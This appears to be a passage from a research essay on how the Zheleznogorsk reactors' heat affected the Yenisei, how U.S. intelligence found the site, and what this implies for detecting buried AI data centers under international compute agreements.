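A third effect, unrelated to heat, was the loss of drifting ice from upstream. Before 1967, this ice came down from the upper river every autumn and helped form ice jams and ice bridges. Zemilova writes that after the dam closed, the middle Yenisei supplied almost no ice to the reaches below. This shortened the stretch that produced slush, and the edge of the solid ice advanced upstream more slowly. At Kazachinskoye, freeze-up began 20 to 25 days later than before.

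### Whether the dam's open water reached the outfall

Zemilova writes that the open-water stretch extends 50 to 200 km below the dam, depending on the weather and on how much water the turbines release. Shaparev and colleagues say it can extend up to 300 km. With the outfall 110 to 120 km below the dam, the open water would have reached it in many winters but might have stopped short in a hard one. If the outfall was 85 km below the dam, as Waters and colleagues write, open water would have reached it more often.

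Two observations show that the dam can keep the river open without heat from the reactors. Krasnoyarsk is upstream of the outfall, so the reactors' heat never reached it, yet Zemilova found ice records there for only two years between 1970 and 2019 (1982 and 1996). An Anadolu caption to news pictures from the region, *Hydroelectric power prevents Russia's Yenisey River from freezing even record-breaking cold*, also attributes the open water to the hydroelectric station and describes the river as unfrozen at −50 °C.

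The other observation is a satellite image that Shaparev and colleagues obtained for 11 January 2020, almost ten years after ADE-2 closed. Steam fog lined the river almost continuously for about 200 km below the dam, with separate patches as far as 300 km. An enlarged section of the image near the village of Kononovo, 140 km below the dam, shows fog a little downstream of the old outfall. Steam fog forms over open water, and the researchers found that its extent generally matched the ice-free stretch. One image cannot show what happens every winter, but this one shows that the river near Zheleznogorsk can be ice-free in January without heat from a reactor.

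The reactors may still have affected the ice while they ran. Their heat could have extended the open water further downstream, or kept a separate patch open in winters when the water from the dam froze before reaching the outfall.

### How much open water the reactors could sustain

The open-water formula requires a value for the heat lost per square metre. *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors* (2000), by Zhang and von Hippel, gives a typical range of 20 to 40 watts per square metre for each degree that added heat warms a cooling pond. In a Siberian January, with little sun, the temperature without that heat is close to the air temperature, so water just above freezing under air at −18 °C would lose 360 to 720 watts per square metre.

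Measurements on the Yenisei support a value in this range. In *A Measurement Complex for Studying the Thermophysical Characteristics of the Yenisei River* (2025), Zavoruev and colleagues report that the river cools by 2 °C in winter over the first 40 km below the dam. At the average January flow, the river loses about 19,700 MW of heat over that stretch. It is about 600 m wide at the city's water intake, and Waters and colleagues give an average width of 1,000 m at Krasnoyarsk. These widths give a heat loss of 490 to 820 watts per square metre for water a few degrees above freezing.

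The estimates below assume 600 watts per square metre, the mean January flow for each period, and no drifting ice to melt. Each range for the 1960s is based on the reactors' design power at one end and their later power at the other.

| January | Reactors running | Heat into the river | Warming after full mixing | Open water from reactor heat alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | AD | Up to 1,450 MW | 0.6 °C | 2.4 km² |
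| 1963 | AD, ADE-1 | 2,900–4,000 MW | 1.2–1.6 °C | 5–7 km² |
| 1967 | All three | 3,700–5,400 MW | 1.5–2.2 °C | 6–9 km² |
| 1980s | All three | About 5,400 MW | 0.5 °C | 9 km² |
| 2000s | ADE-2 at reduced power | About 440 MW | 0.04 °C | 0.7 km² |

Nine square kilometres of open water would cover 9 km of river at a width of 1,000 m, or 15 km at 600 m. At −50 °C the same range of heat-loss values gives only 3 to 5 square kilometres, so the opening would be much shorter. A strip of open water along one bank could have been several times as long as a full-width opening if most of the heat stayed in the strip.

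The reactors alone could therefore have kept several kilometres of the Yenisei free of ice in the mid-1960s, but not 200 km. The dam brought so much extra water past the outfall that the same heat warmed the mixed river only about a quarter as much as before, though it could still prevent the same area of ice.

The formula also gives a rough check on the dam's effect. At 3 °C and the average January flow, the water passing Krasnoyarsk carries about 29,600 MW of heat relative to water at freezing point. If the surface loses 600 watts per square metre, this heat would keep 49 square kilometres open, or 49 km of river at a width of 1,000 m. The water would reach freezing point roughly 90 km below the dam, 20 to 30 km before the outfall. This is within Zemilova's range but far short of the fog in the 2020 image. Milder weather before the image and the time slush needs to form a solid cover once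 the water reaches freezing point would help to explain the difference. Both would also lengthen the stretch of water that the reactors keep open.

Adding 5,400 MW to the dam's heat would have lengthened the open stretch by perhaps 9 to 15 km. The stretch varied by 150 km from one winter to another, so the difference would be hard to find in ordinary ice records. It would be even harder to find in Zemilova's comparison of averages for 1950–1980 and 1981–2019. The first period includes winters before the reactors started, winters with only the reactors and winters with both the reactors and the dam. The second includes winters before and after the reactors closed, and a warming climate also delayed freezing during those years.

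### Warm water along the right bank

The warming figures in the table assume that the reactors' water had mixed with the whole river, which happened only a long way downstream. Waters and colleagues give an average depth of only 2 m at Krasnoyarsk, so turbulence mixes the water from top to bottom fairly quickly, but mixing across a width of 1,000 m is much slower. Islands downstream of the plant divide the river into channels, and warm water can stay in one channel until it rejoins another.

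Nobody has published temperatures across the plume, but the Combine's radioactive discharges marked the water as a dye would. In August and September 1990, while the AD and ADE-1 reactors were still running, specialists from the Soviet hydrometeorology committee and scientists from the Krasnoyarsk Research Centre surveyed the river from Krasnoyarsk to Igarka. In the middle of the jet at the outlet, they measured a gamma dose rate of 3,000 microroentgens an hour, at least 200 times the natural background.

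The team found heavier contamination on the right side of the river, where the outlet was, than on the left. An English summary of the results gives two distances, 250 km along the "right side" and 50 km along the "right bank", and does not explain the difference. Part of the pattern comes from sediment, which settles in quiet water near the banks and stays there for years, so contamination in the sediment depends on where particles settled as well as how the water mixed. Waters and colleagues attribute much of the contamination of the floodplain to two great floods, in 1966 and 1988.

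Dissolved substances are a better guide to the heat. In 1994 only ADE-2 was running, and river water that passed once through its control-rod channels still carried radioactivity into the Yenisei. Waters and colleagues list the total releases for that year and the average concentrations at two places downstream. Dividing each release by the river's average yearly flow, 2,760 cubic metres a second, gives the concentration there would have been if the release had mixed completely with the river.

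| Radioactive substance | Released in 1994 (GBq) | If fully mixed (Bq/L) | Measured 250 m below the outlet (Bq/L) | Measured 10–15 km below (Bq/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium-24 | 68,894 | 0.79 | 19 | 2.3 |
| Phosphorus-32 | 18,093 | 0.21 | 1.9 | 0.44 |
| Cobalt-60 | 77.7 | 0.0009 | 0.011 | 0.0030 |

At 250 m, the concentrations were 9 to 24 times the fully mixed value. Near the village of Bolshoi Balchug on the right bank, 10 to 15 km downstream, they were still 2 to 3.5 times that value. Decay hardly affects the comparison, because the water covered that distance in about two hours and sodium-24 has a half-life of 15 hours. The main weakness is that the samplers' exact positions are unknown, and a sample from the middle of the plume would exaggerate the contrast with the rest of the river.

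If the heat from AD and ADE-1 spread in the same way, the plume's temperature in the 1980s can be estimated. Their 4,000 MW would have warmed the fully mixed river by 0.4 °C in January. By the same ratios, the water would have been roughly 4 to 10 °C warmer than its surroundings 250 m below the outlet, and about 1 °C warmer near Bolshoi Balchug. The surface may have been warmer still at first, because hot water tends to float. A person on the right bank could easily have seen steam and open water near the outlet while a thermometer on the left bank showed nothing unusual.

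The radioactivity travelled much further downstream than the heat. *Migration of radioactive contaminants discharged into the Yenisei river* (2002), by scientists at Typhoon, a research association in Obninsk, draws on regular monitoring near the outfall and on field studies. Another Typhoon paper, *Transference of radionuclides in the Yenisej river*, reports caesium, cobalt, zinc, manganese and europium in the riverbed as far as Dudinka, more than 1,900 km downstream. Nikiforov (2001), reporting for Bellona, writes that a spokesman for the Combine acknowledged traces as far as Igarka. Caesium-137 takes 30 years to lose half its radioactivity and clings to sediment, whereas in winter the river loses its extra heat to the air within tens of kilometres. Contamination far downstream is therefore not evidence that the river stayed free of ice over the same distance.

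### What satellites could detect

A thermal satellite image records infrared radiation from the surface, so it can show warm water directly. Cochran and Norris identified two warm streams in LANDSAT images from 1989. The streams support the idea that the plume kept its shape for some distance, but they don't show how much ice the heat prevented.

At ordinary flows, the Yenisei is unlikely to have diluted 6,000 MW of heat from the three reactors enough to escape detection by ASTER, a thermal sensor launched in December 1999 that could distinguish differences of about 0.2 °C. Zhang and von Hippel suggest that perfect mixing might have made up to 6,000 MW undetectable, but they also calculate that diluting 1,000 MW to a rise of 0.2 °C takes 1,200 cubic metres a second, so 6,000 MW would need 7,200. After the dam opened, the monthly average flow stayed between about 2,060 and 3,440 cubic metres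 a second, at which 6,000 MW would warm the mixed river by 0.4 to 0.7 °C.

The river's natural cooling makes such a small rise harder to detect. If the water cools by 2 °C over 40 km in winter, a 0.5 °C rise offsets only 10 km of cooling. Zavoruev and colleagues also found irregular swings of up to 8 °C below the dam in late summer and autumn. An analyst would do better to look for the edge between warm water on the right and cooler water on the left than to compare average temperatures above and below the plant.

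Zhang and von Hippel propose hiding a reactor's heat by discharging it through a long perforated pipe in deep water. The Zheleznogorsk outlet was just below the surface near the right bank of the Yenisei, which has little deep water. Landsat-5's sensor could distinguish temperature differences of 0.5 to 1 °C in pixels 120 m wide, so it could probably have detected a plume several degrees warmer than the river if the plume was wide enough to fill one or two pixels. In 1987, the same satellite recorded a plume up to 10 °C warmer than the surrounding water at Mayak, where the reactors discharged into a lake. Zhang and von Hippel reproduce that image but include none of Zheleznogorsk.

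Comparing thermal images from before and after the shutdowns could distinguish the reactors' heat from the dam's. The best test would be 1992, when AD and ADE-1 closed and up to about 3,200 MW of heat stopped entering the river. The dam kept operating, so if a warm strip along the right bank disappeared between the winters of 1991–92 and 1992–93, it almost certainly came from those reactors. The closure of ADE-2 in 2010 would be a weaker test, because that reactor was probably warming the mixed river by only a few hundredths of a degree on a cold day.

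No such comparison appears to have been published. Landsat-5 passed over the same place only every 16 days, and Shaparev and colleagues write that clouds cover Krasnoyarsk for at least half the year. Steam fog also blocks the view, because its droplets give off infrared radiation and the sensor measures the fog instead of the water. In 2020, fog formed when the wind was below about 1 metre a second, so the most useful images would come from clear winter days with some wind.

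## What Soviet planners and American intelligence recorded

Soviet scientists saw heat as a threat to secrecy in 1945, before they had built a plutonium reactor. American analysts knew that cooling water could help them estimate how much plutonium a plant made. Yet their declassified accounts of finding Zheleznogorsk, which they called Dodonovo, mention informants, a railway, a new town and mine workings, but no warm water. The accounts mention the Yenisei only to give the site's location. No declassified document has turned up in which an American analyst used the river's temperature or its missing ice as evidence of the reactors.

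### Kurchatov's warning about steam

Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* quotes a letter that Kurchatov wrote on 14 November 1945 to Lavrenti Beria, the security chief who ran the Soviet atomic project. Planners had meant to put the first plutonium works, later called Mayak, near the Ufa River in the Urals, in a design that used cooling towers with water at about 80 °C. Kurchatov warned that the towers would give off a great deal of steam, especially in winter, which would compromise the plant's concealment. He urged Beria to move the works to Lake Kyzyltash, which held enough water to cool the plant without towers.

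The main argument against the lake was that enemy pilots could navigate by it. Kurchatov replied that the area had many lakes of similar shape. The planners chose the lake, and Bukharin considers secrecy the main factor in the move.

A cooling tower releases all the heat into the air at one spot. At the first reactor's starting power of 100 MWt, a tower would have evaporated about 150 tonnes of water an hour. The same 100 MW spread over 10 square kilometres of lake would have warmed the surface by only a quarter to half a degree, based on Zhang and von Hippel's figures for heat loss. Kurchatov overstated the lake's advantage when he claimed it would produce no steam, because open water also steams in severe cold. But thin fog over a lake looks much more natural than a white column above a tower.

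Kurchatov was worried about what a pilot could see, and pilots, unlike later thermal satellites, could not see warm water.

The Soviet planners did not apply his advice everywhere. By 1957 they were building six large cooling towers at the plutonium site near Tomsk, now Seversk, and in 1958 they showed a film of some of the towers at an international conference. Zheleznogorsk followed the earlier approach more closely, using river water to cool its reactors, but no known Soviet document records hiding steam as the planners' reason. A large river was also the simplest heat sink for reactors of that size.

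### Why the planners chose a mountain

The reactors were built underground to protect them from air attack, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Rosatom expands fuel reprocessing complex*. This is a modern explanation of a decision made in 1950, eight years before the first reactor started. Bukharin, writing about the closed nuclear cities in general, says planners put them in dense forest far inside the country to hide them from foreign spies and help them survive atomic bombing. Neither source mentions heat as a reason for digging into the mountain.

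Protection is a more convincing reason than secrecy for the tunnels themselves. The works near Tomsk, founded only a year earlier, needed as much secrecy, but the Soviet government built them on the surface. A single buried plant makes more sense as a reserve that could keep making plutonium after bombers had destroyed the others.

Tunnelling on this scale also created secrecy problems, because more than 27,000 prisoners were working at Zheleznogorsk in 1953 and any of them could eventually talk. The authorities generally sent prisoners to nuclear sites only if they had at least three years left to serve, then moved them to the remote Vorkuta camps to finish their sentences. Soldiers who had worked on construction signed a promise to stay silent for 25 years. New residents of the closed cities promised not to disclose the names of nearby towns, rivers and lakes. The authorities kept the river's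 name secret because it would help to locate the city, not necessarily because the water was warm.

### How the Americans found Dodonovo

*Mission to Birch Woods* is the fullest American account. Its author, Lowenhaupt, was a CIA analyst who chose nuclear targets for U-2 spy planes in 1957. His sources had already told the agency that a second generation of Soviet atomic sites lay around Novosibirsk, Tomsk and Krasnoyarsk. The Soviet government had closed Krasnoyarsk to foreigners by 1948, so diplomats could not go and look.

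In early 1951 a defector whom Lowenhaupt calls Icarus reported that many trainloads of mining equipment had gone to the site the year before. The equipment came from Wismut, the Soviet uranium-mining company in East Germany, so Icarus concluded that the new enterprise would also mine uranium. The excavation was actually for underground reactors.

Soviet censors then narrowed the search by accident. The interior ministry published an annual list of administrative centres, and by 1952 it had dropped every centre in the area bounded by the Yenisei, the river Kan and the Trans-Siberian Railway. Anyone who compared old and new editions could see roughly where the secret site was.

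A German prisoner of war who had spent several years there as a construction worker reached West Germany and passed on hearsay about many kilometres of concrete-lined tunnels. In early 1957 the Americans recovered a camera balloon in the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska, that had drifted across the Soviet Union. Its photographs showed a new city with apartment houses, laboratories, warehouses and machine shops, next to what Lowenhaupt calls a vast mining enterprise. He described the installation as "possibly underground".

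On 27 May 1957 an interagency committee made Krasnoyarsk one of three prime targets for U-2 flights over central Asia and Siberia. The site was under heavy cloud during the flight meant to cover it that August.

Analysts had to know fairly well where a target was before a U-2 could photograph it. The best pictures, taken straight down, covered a strip only five miles (8 km) wide, and Siberia is thousands of kilometres across. A pilot could not have searched it for a river warmed by a reactor. At this stage, informants and published lists were much more useful for locating the site than any physical effect it had on its surroundings.

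### The hot elevator shaft

Burr (2018), in *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957*, describes a CIA report in which a source who had been at the plant described "tremendous heat" rising from the elevator shaft through the day, and sweating workers who went to a free buffet for milk. The source said that the installations were entirely underground, with eight watchtowers around the perimeter, and that workers were closely controlled when they moved between workshops. He also said that some people there were convinced that it was an atomic plant, but the guards were under strict orders not to discuss the subject.

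Burr suggests that the source may have been a returned German prisoner of war. A former guard or soldier seems at least as likely, because the source knew which regulation the troops were told about at every opportunity. Burr also places the source at the plant in mid-1957, but the prisoners of war from Tomsk whom Lowenhaupt mentions had gone home in 1954.

He was probably not describing reactor heat, because the AD reactor did not start until August 1958, about a year after his time there. Natural warmth from the rock doesn't explain it well either. Rock typically warms by about 25 °C per kilometre of depth, so at 250 m it would be only about 6 °C warmer than the ground near the surface, which averages a few degrees above freezing in this region.

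Construction and equipment tests are more likely sources of the heat. Concrete gives off roughly 100 megajoules per cubic metre as it sets, so pouring 1,000 cubic metres a day would have released more than 1 MW into the tunnels. Compressors, welding sets, pumps and lamps would have added more heat. Steam piped in from outside is another possible source. Photo interpreters later thought a heating plant on the surface might have been under construction by 1956, and they saw steam lines running from it to one of the railway tunnels. If the plant was working by 1957, the builders could have used its steam to warm and dry the caverns.

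A hot shaft would have been poor evidence of reactor power even after 1958, because the air carried away so little of the heat. The shaft was also inside a guarded perimeter, so a person with access could report its heat but an outside observer could not measure it.

### Photographs of the site in the 1960s

By January 1965 American analysts had usable photographs of Dodonovo. A memorandum by the head of the CIA's photographic intelligence division accompanied two pictures enlarged 20 times for the agency's nuclear analysts (CIA's *Photographic Enlargements of the Dodonovo Atomic Energy Complex, USSR* (1965)). One apparently showed the northern operational area, but the memorandum contains no interpretation of either picture.

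The most detailed declassified description of the surface is the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Dodonovo Atomic Energy Complex* (1970). The centre analysed aerial and satellite pictures for American intelligence, and this report covers the town and its industry. The built-up area ran for about 16 km along the lowland east of the Yenisei, in a strip about 2 km wide. The interpreters listed housing, greenhouses, railway yards, a river port, two heating plants and a demolished labour camp. They also traced several connections to the mountain, even though they could not see inside:

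| On the surface | Connection to the underground works |
|---|---|
| Main electrical substation, probably under construction in 1956 | Distributed power from the Krasnoyarsk grid to users that included the underground area |
| Smaller substation | Two 35-kilovolt lines to the underground area |
| First heating plant | Steam lines to the south railway tunnel |
| Second heating plant, built in 1962–63 | Steam lines to the utility tunnels |
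| Concrete plant | Probably served construction of the underground and operational areas |

The steam lines may have been the best clue to the heat in these photographs. The interpreters assigned them to the heating plants, which suggests they thought the steam flowed into the mountain. But a photograph does not show which way steam or hot water flows through a pipe. ADE-2 was heating the city by about 1965, so the lines from 1962–63 may well have been meant to carry reactor heat out.

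If ADE-2 sent 407 MW to the city as hot water that came back 60 °C cooler, the pipe had to carry about 1.6 cubic metres a second and would have been roughly a metre across. Analysts could have tested whether the reactor was heating the city by checking how much smoke the city's heating plants gave off in cold weather. If the plants gave off less smoke after 1964 while the city kept growing, another source was supplying heat. The interpreters describe no such comparison.

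The only cooling tower American analysts listed was fan-driven and belonged to a factory on the surface. They could not work out what this factory made, though they had watched its buildings go up for years, measured them and noted the railway wagons outside. If a factory in plain view was so hard to interpret, they could not have determined how powerful the reactors were from photographs of tunnel entrances alone.

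The 1970 report updated a July 1969 inventory of the entire complex. That inventory should have included any pumping station, intake or outfall on the bank, so it would be a better place to look for comments on the cooling water, but no public copy has turned up.

### What the intelligence estimates established

The American agencies set out their joint conclusions in National Intelligence Estimates, including CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program (NIE 11-2-61)* (1961) and *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program (NIE 11-2A-65)* (1965). Bukharin compares the estimates with what Russian sources have since revealed and finds that by 1965 the United States had correctly identified every Soviet centre producing plutonium or enriched uranium, including Dodonovo. He mainly credits overhead photography, because the Soviet Union could not hide such large works from it.

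Identifying a centre is much easier than measuring its output. Bukharin says Soviet secrecy was very effective at hiding what went on inside buildings that American cameras could see. His best example is uranium enrichment. Engineers at Novouralsk started a pilot gas centrifuge plant in 1957 and had an industrial plant fully operational by 1964. That July, American analysts judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely, partly because the older kind of enrichment plant was so large. A Top Secret paper of September 1969 still treated Soviet centrifuge work as speculative, according to NonPro Archive's *Soviet Nuclear Program*.

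Electricity use was the one good measurement the analysts had for the older enrichment plants, which pumped uranium gas through porous barriers. These plants used enormous amounts of it, and Oak Ridge, the American equivalent, drew about 2,000 MW. The analysts got reasonably accurate figures for the power going into the Soviet plants from photographs and studies of the grid, but remained unsure how efficiently the plants used it. *Decryption of a Picture*, another article by Lowenhaupt, describes an analyst trying to work out how much power flowed to three atomic sites in the Urals. His managers doubted that his method would ever give reliable results.

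Analysts can infer much less about a plutonium reactor from its power lines, because its heat comes from uranium and it uses electricity mainly to pump water. Lines of 35 kilovolts typically carry 10 to 20 MW each, so the two at Dodonovo might have delivered 20 to 40 MW. That would have been enough to run the cooling pumps for AD and ADE-1, even if they had to lift the water more than 100 m, but the same amount of power could also have supplied an underground factory or a very large mine. A reactor also needs less electricity to produce the same heat if its pumps do not have to lift the water far.

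### How analysts used the cooling towers at Tomsk

At Tomsk the Americans could photograph and measure the heat sink. A U-2 photographed the site in clear weather on 21 August 1957. In September 1958, at a conference in Geneva, the Soviet delegation announced a new nuclear power station "somewhere in Siberia" and showed a film about it. Lowenhaupt explains in *Somewhere in Siberia* how the CIA matched the film to the aerial photographs and then estimated the reactor's power.

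The Soviet delegation said that each unit made 100 MW of electricity at 22% efficiency. That implies about 455 MW of heat, of which 355 MW was waste. Lowenhaupt remembered that the cooling towers in the U-2 photographs were about the same size as those at a coal-fired power station in Tomsk. His colleagues knew from Soviet technical literature that each of the coal station's towers removed 200 to 220 MW of heat. Counting the towers serving a reactor would therefore give a rough estimate of its waste heat.

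Witnesses who had seen the film disagreed about the number, giving anything from two to five. Lowenhaupt went to the last showing and counted four. He took one to be a spare, because the station had three turbines and Soviet designers usually gave each turbine its own tower. His calculation was:

3 × 200 + 100 = 700 MW

A station that produces 100 MW of electricity from 700 MW of heat has an efficiency of about 14%, not 22%. Two towers would have been enough for the Soviet figure.

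Charles Reeves, who collected Soviet books and journals on power stations, checked this by identifying the turbines. Soviet engineers normally spaced the beams of a turbine hall 6 m apart, which gave him a scale for the pictures. He matched the machines to the low-pressure end of a turbine illustrated in a Soviet journal of November 1957. Each took 298 tonnes of steam an hour at about 108 °C and made 32 MW of electricity. If the steam condensed and cooled to 30 °C, it gave up about 212 MW. Subtracting the turbine's 32 MW leaves 180 MW for the tower, which is close enough to the 200 MW estimate to make the identification credible.

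Another analyst, Frank McKeon, took the core to be 7.5 m high because a gauge in the control room showed that a control rod could travel that far. This is close to the fuel column height of about 7 m that Diakov later described for Soviet production reactors.

But the analysts could not determine the reactor's power from the towers alone, because the U-2 photographs also showed a discharge line from the reactor's main pumping station. If the water that cooled the core circulated in a closed circuit, the reactor made about 700 MW, of which 100 MW became electricity and 600 MW was removed by the towers. If fresh water passed through the core once and left by the discharge line, the analysts calculated that the reactor could make 1,700 MW, with the additional 1,000 MW leaving in the discharged water.

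Lowenhaupt gives the flow through the reactor as 42,000 gallons, without a unit of time. If he meant US gallons a minute, or about 2.65 cubic metres a second, his figures are consistent. Heated by 1,700 MW, water entering at 10 °C would leave the core at about 163 °C. It would then lose 63 °C while giving up 700 MW in the steam generators. It would enter the discharge line at about 100 °C, which matches Lowenhaupt's statement that the water would leave the steam generators near boiling point.

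The uncertainty mattered because plutonium output rises with reactor power. An analyst who counted only the towers could have underestimated both power and output by more than half. Diakov later described the circuit of the first dual-purpose reactor at Seversk as closed, which favours the lower figure for normal operation. Analysts in 1958 would have had to know whether hot water was flowing out of the discharge line to choose between the two figures.

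### What analysts could have estimated at Dodonovo

At Dodonovo, the analysts had no cooling towers from which to estimate even part of the reactors' heat. The interpreters also could not measure a reactor building or match a turbine to a journal illustration, and the site did not appear in a Soviet film shown at Geneva.

In winter, though, open water in the ice could have given a rough estimate of the heat entering the river. If a photograph from the mid-1960s had shown 7 square kilometres of open water with no other explanation, heat losses of 360 to 720 watts per square metre would imply a source of about 2,500 to 5,000 MW. That would be strong evidence of large reactors, but it would not show whether there were two or three. Ice drifting from upstream would have made the estimate too low, and water that stayed open naturally would have made it too high. After the Krasnoyarsk dam began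 operating in 1967, the method would have worked badly or not at all.

There was therefore little time to use it. U-2 flights over the Soviet Union ended in 1960, after Soviet air defences shot one down. The first American photographic satellites, Corona, began returning film that August, which left seven winters before the dam opened. Cloud was a frequent problem. The CIA memorandum *Tomsk Atomic Energy Installation* reports that heavy cloud hid most of the site in a satellite picture, while photographs from an aircraft covered all of it.

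Some of this evidence may still exist. A report in the *Nuclear Weapons Databook* series uses Corona satellite photographs of the closed cities, collected by Bukharin. A clear winter photograph of the right bank from before 1967 could show whether the reactors left open water in the ice, and might settle the question better than any intelligence memorandum.

Krypton-85 offered another way to estimate plutonium output. Chemists release this radioactive gas when they dissolve used fuel to extract plutonium, and it can travel thousands of kilometres. Bukharin writes that an American network for detecting nuclear explosions also picked up releases from the processing of nuclear material. But gas from several plants mixes in the atmosphere, so such measurements are better for estimating national production than one site's share.

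### Which clues led to the site

The clues in the American record were useful for different things. Several helped to locate the works or showed that people were digging, but few indicated a reactor:

| Clue | Evidence in the American record | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Closed area | Place names missing from the Soviet list by 1952 | Approximate location |
| Railway | Mining equipment reported in 1951; tracks and a railway tunnel in later photographs | Large excavation and a way into it |
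| Informants | Hearsay about concrete tunnels; the 1957 account of an underground plant | Underground works, probably atomic |
| Town | Balloon photographs recovered in early 1957 | Size and importance |
| Spoil | A "vast mining enterprise" in the same photographs, but no published measurement of the waste rock | Excavation, not its purpose |
| Power lines | Two 35-kilovolt lines described in 1970 | Industrial activity underground |
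| Warm water | No known use | Could have indicated large reactors |

The informants and the photographs were the most important sources, and they were most useful together. Icarus thought the site was a uranium mine, and the balloon photographs alone would have supported him. But the tunnels the German prisoner described were lined with concrete, which would be an odd expense in an ordinary mine and suggested that they were meant for permanent use. The photographs showed that the project was large enough to justify a new city, which hearsay could not establish.

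Waste rock could also have been useful. The rock the builders removed would have expanded to about 10 million cubic metres once broken up. Piled 20 m high, it would cover half a square kilometre, an area easy to see from the air. Comparing its volume from year to year would have shown how fast the caverns were growing, but not what was going into them.

It is less clear how the analysts decided that Dodonovo made plutonium. Lowenhaupt's experience with Tomsk shows how easily they could be wrong about a site's purpose. Laboratories found slightly enriched uranium, but no trace of plutonium, on a fur hat that a former resident had worn there. He concluded that the site enriched uranium and probably had no reactor. The U-2 photographs then showed both an enrichment plant and a reactor area. For Dodonovo he had no such sample, and the reactors were hidden inside the mountain.

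The analysts must have received the decisive evidence between 1957, when Lowenhaupt still referred to a mining site, and 1965, when, by Bukharin's account, they had correctly identified the site's purpose. During those years two reactors, and later three, discharged hot water into a river that froze in winter. Lowenhaupt writes that he had wanted aerial photographs of a plutonium reactor partly to learn its "cooling water consumption", so the analysts had good reason to examine the river. The 1961 and 1965 estimates and the 1969 inventory are the documents most likely to show whether they did.

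## What the reactors imply for buried computing

Governments that agreed to limit advanced AI would each want to check that the others were complying. Inspectors could count the chips in a declared data center, but they would first have to find an undeclared one, and satellites couldn't see computer halls buried in rock. Once a buried site was running, its electricity use and waste heat would be among the few things an outsider could still measure.

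### Why an undeclared site would matter

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) covers two kinds of violation. One is training an AI model without permission, for example with more computation than the agreement allows. The other is having a data center that breaks the agreed limits on size, number or location. An undeclared data center in a mountain would be a violation of the second kind just by existing, and its owner could use it to commit the first.

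They describe ten methods of verification. Five need little or no cooperation from the suspected country: satellite observation, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Three others are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers, and the last two rely on chips that report their location or use. Inspectors have to know where a site is, and a chip can report on itself only if its maker has built in the means. The search for an undeclared site would therefore depend mostly on the first five methods.

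Wasil and colleagues call infrared imaging particularly promising because computing hardware gives off a lot of heat that is difficult to mask. But they also say that underground construction, or releasing heat into a large body of water, could defeat remote sensing. Both statements can be true, depending on the amounts of heat and water. The reactors are useful here because they sent roughly known amounts of heat out of the rock and into identifiable sinks.

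Even a site no larger than the Halden reactor would be worth finding. Wasil and colleagues put the training of the most powerful models of 2024 at about 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Suppose a 30 MW site uses Nvidia's H100 chips, released in 2022, and each needs 1.5 kW including its share of the server and cooling. The site could then run 20,000 chips. If each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, around 40% of its rated speed, together they do 8 × 10¹⁸ a second and reach 10²⁵ in about two weeks. This is only a rough guide to what 30 MW can do, because developers have since trained models with more computation and newer chips do more work for the same power.

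### Two readings of the precedents

Reactors ran inside rock for 52 years at Zheleznogorsk and 59 years at Halden. On an optimistic reading, this means a data center that produces a lot of heat could also run underground for decades. Cooling difficulties caused by the rock did not close either site, and the cooling failure at Lucens could equally have happened in a surface building. An inspector who hears of a very large data center in a mountain should therefore not dismiss the report as physically implausible.

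The other reading is that all of these plants needed a heat sink at the surface, which an observer could have examined. Their heat went into rivers, a paper mill, heating networks and the open air. Only the Army's designs for sealed shelters kept the heat inside, and those were meant to operate for days or weeks.

Both readings are correct as far as they go, but the evidence for the second has a gap. The comparison includes only plants the public now knows about, so it cannot show how often a buried plant escapes notice. Conservation of energy means that any buried plant needs a heat sink, whatever the sample, but it doesn't mean that anyone would notice the sink. American analysts identified Dodonovo from informants and photographs, and are not known to have used the warm river.

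### How the sizes compare

Halden and Lucens each produced about as much heat as a data center drawing roughly 25 to 30 MW, which is small by current standards. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data center, at about 946 MW. If it drew that much continuously, it would produce over 30 times as much heat as Lucens at full power, but under half as much as one Zheleznogorsk reactor at the assumed 2,000 MWt. The three Zheleznogorsk reactors together put about 5,400 MW of heat into the Yenisei on a winter day, nearly six times what Colossus 2 would produce.

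The closest match for the largest AI site, Colossus 2, is ADE-2 in its last years, when it probably averaged about 1,000 MWt. Chooz A is also close, at 1,040 MWt, though about 320 MW of that left as electricity. Colossus 2 is on the surface, and no AI data center of that size is known to be underground. But people have excavated space for comparable heat sources and cooled them, with the budgets of a plutonium program and a commercial power station.

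The smaller reactors correspond to data centers of a size that satellite analysts find hard to identify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings and lack clear visual features. A 30 MW data center could be hard to recognise even above ground, so burying one would deprive analysts of less evidence than burying a 1,000 MW campus.

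### What the heat would do to a river

The heat formulas given at the start show how three heat loads would affect two hypothetical rivers. The small river is 20 m wide and carries 20 cubic metres of water a second. The large one is 600 m wide and carries 2,000 cubic metres a second, similar to the Yenisei in winter since the dam was built. All the figures assume that all the heat enters the water. The ice figures also assume that each square metre of surface loses 600 watts, as on a January day at −18 °C.

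| Heat load | Small river: warming after mixing | Small river: length kept open | Large river: warming after mixing | Large river: length kept open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 MW | 0.36 °C | 2.5 km | 0.004 °C | 80 m |
| 300 MW | 3.6 °C | 25 km | 0.04 °C | 800 m |
| 1,000 MW | 12 °C | 83 km | 0.12 °C | 2.8 km |

The 83 km estimate is too long because water at 12 °C loses heat faster than water near freezing. Correcting for this gives about 65 km.

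In practice, a 1,000 MW site could not use the small river in this way. Green Mountain, a Norwegian data center company, has a site at Rennesøy in a former NATO ammunition store, inside a mountain beside a fjord that supplies its cooling water. Statsforvalteren's *Tillatelse til virksomhet etter forurensningsloven* (2026), the site's pollution permit, allows the cooling water to leave at most 10 °C warmer than it entered. Under the same limit, 30 MW needs 0.7 cubic metres of water a second, 300 MW needs 7, and 1,000 MW needs 24, which is more than the small river carries. A 1,000 MW site would therefore need another heat sink. If it used evaporative cooling towers, it would turn some 400 litres of water a second into vapour, which in cold weather would form a white cloud like the one Kurchatov warned Beria about.

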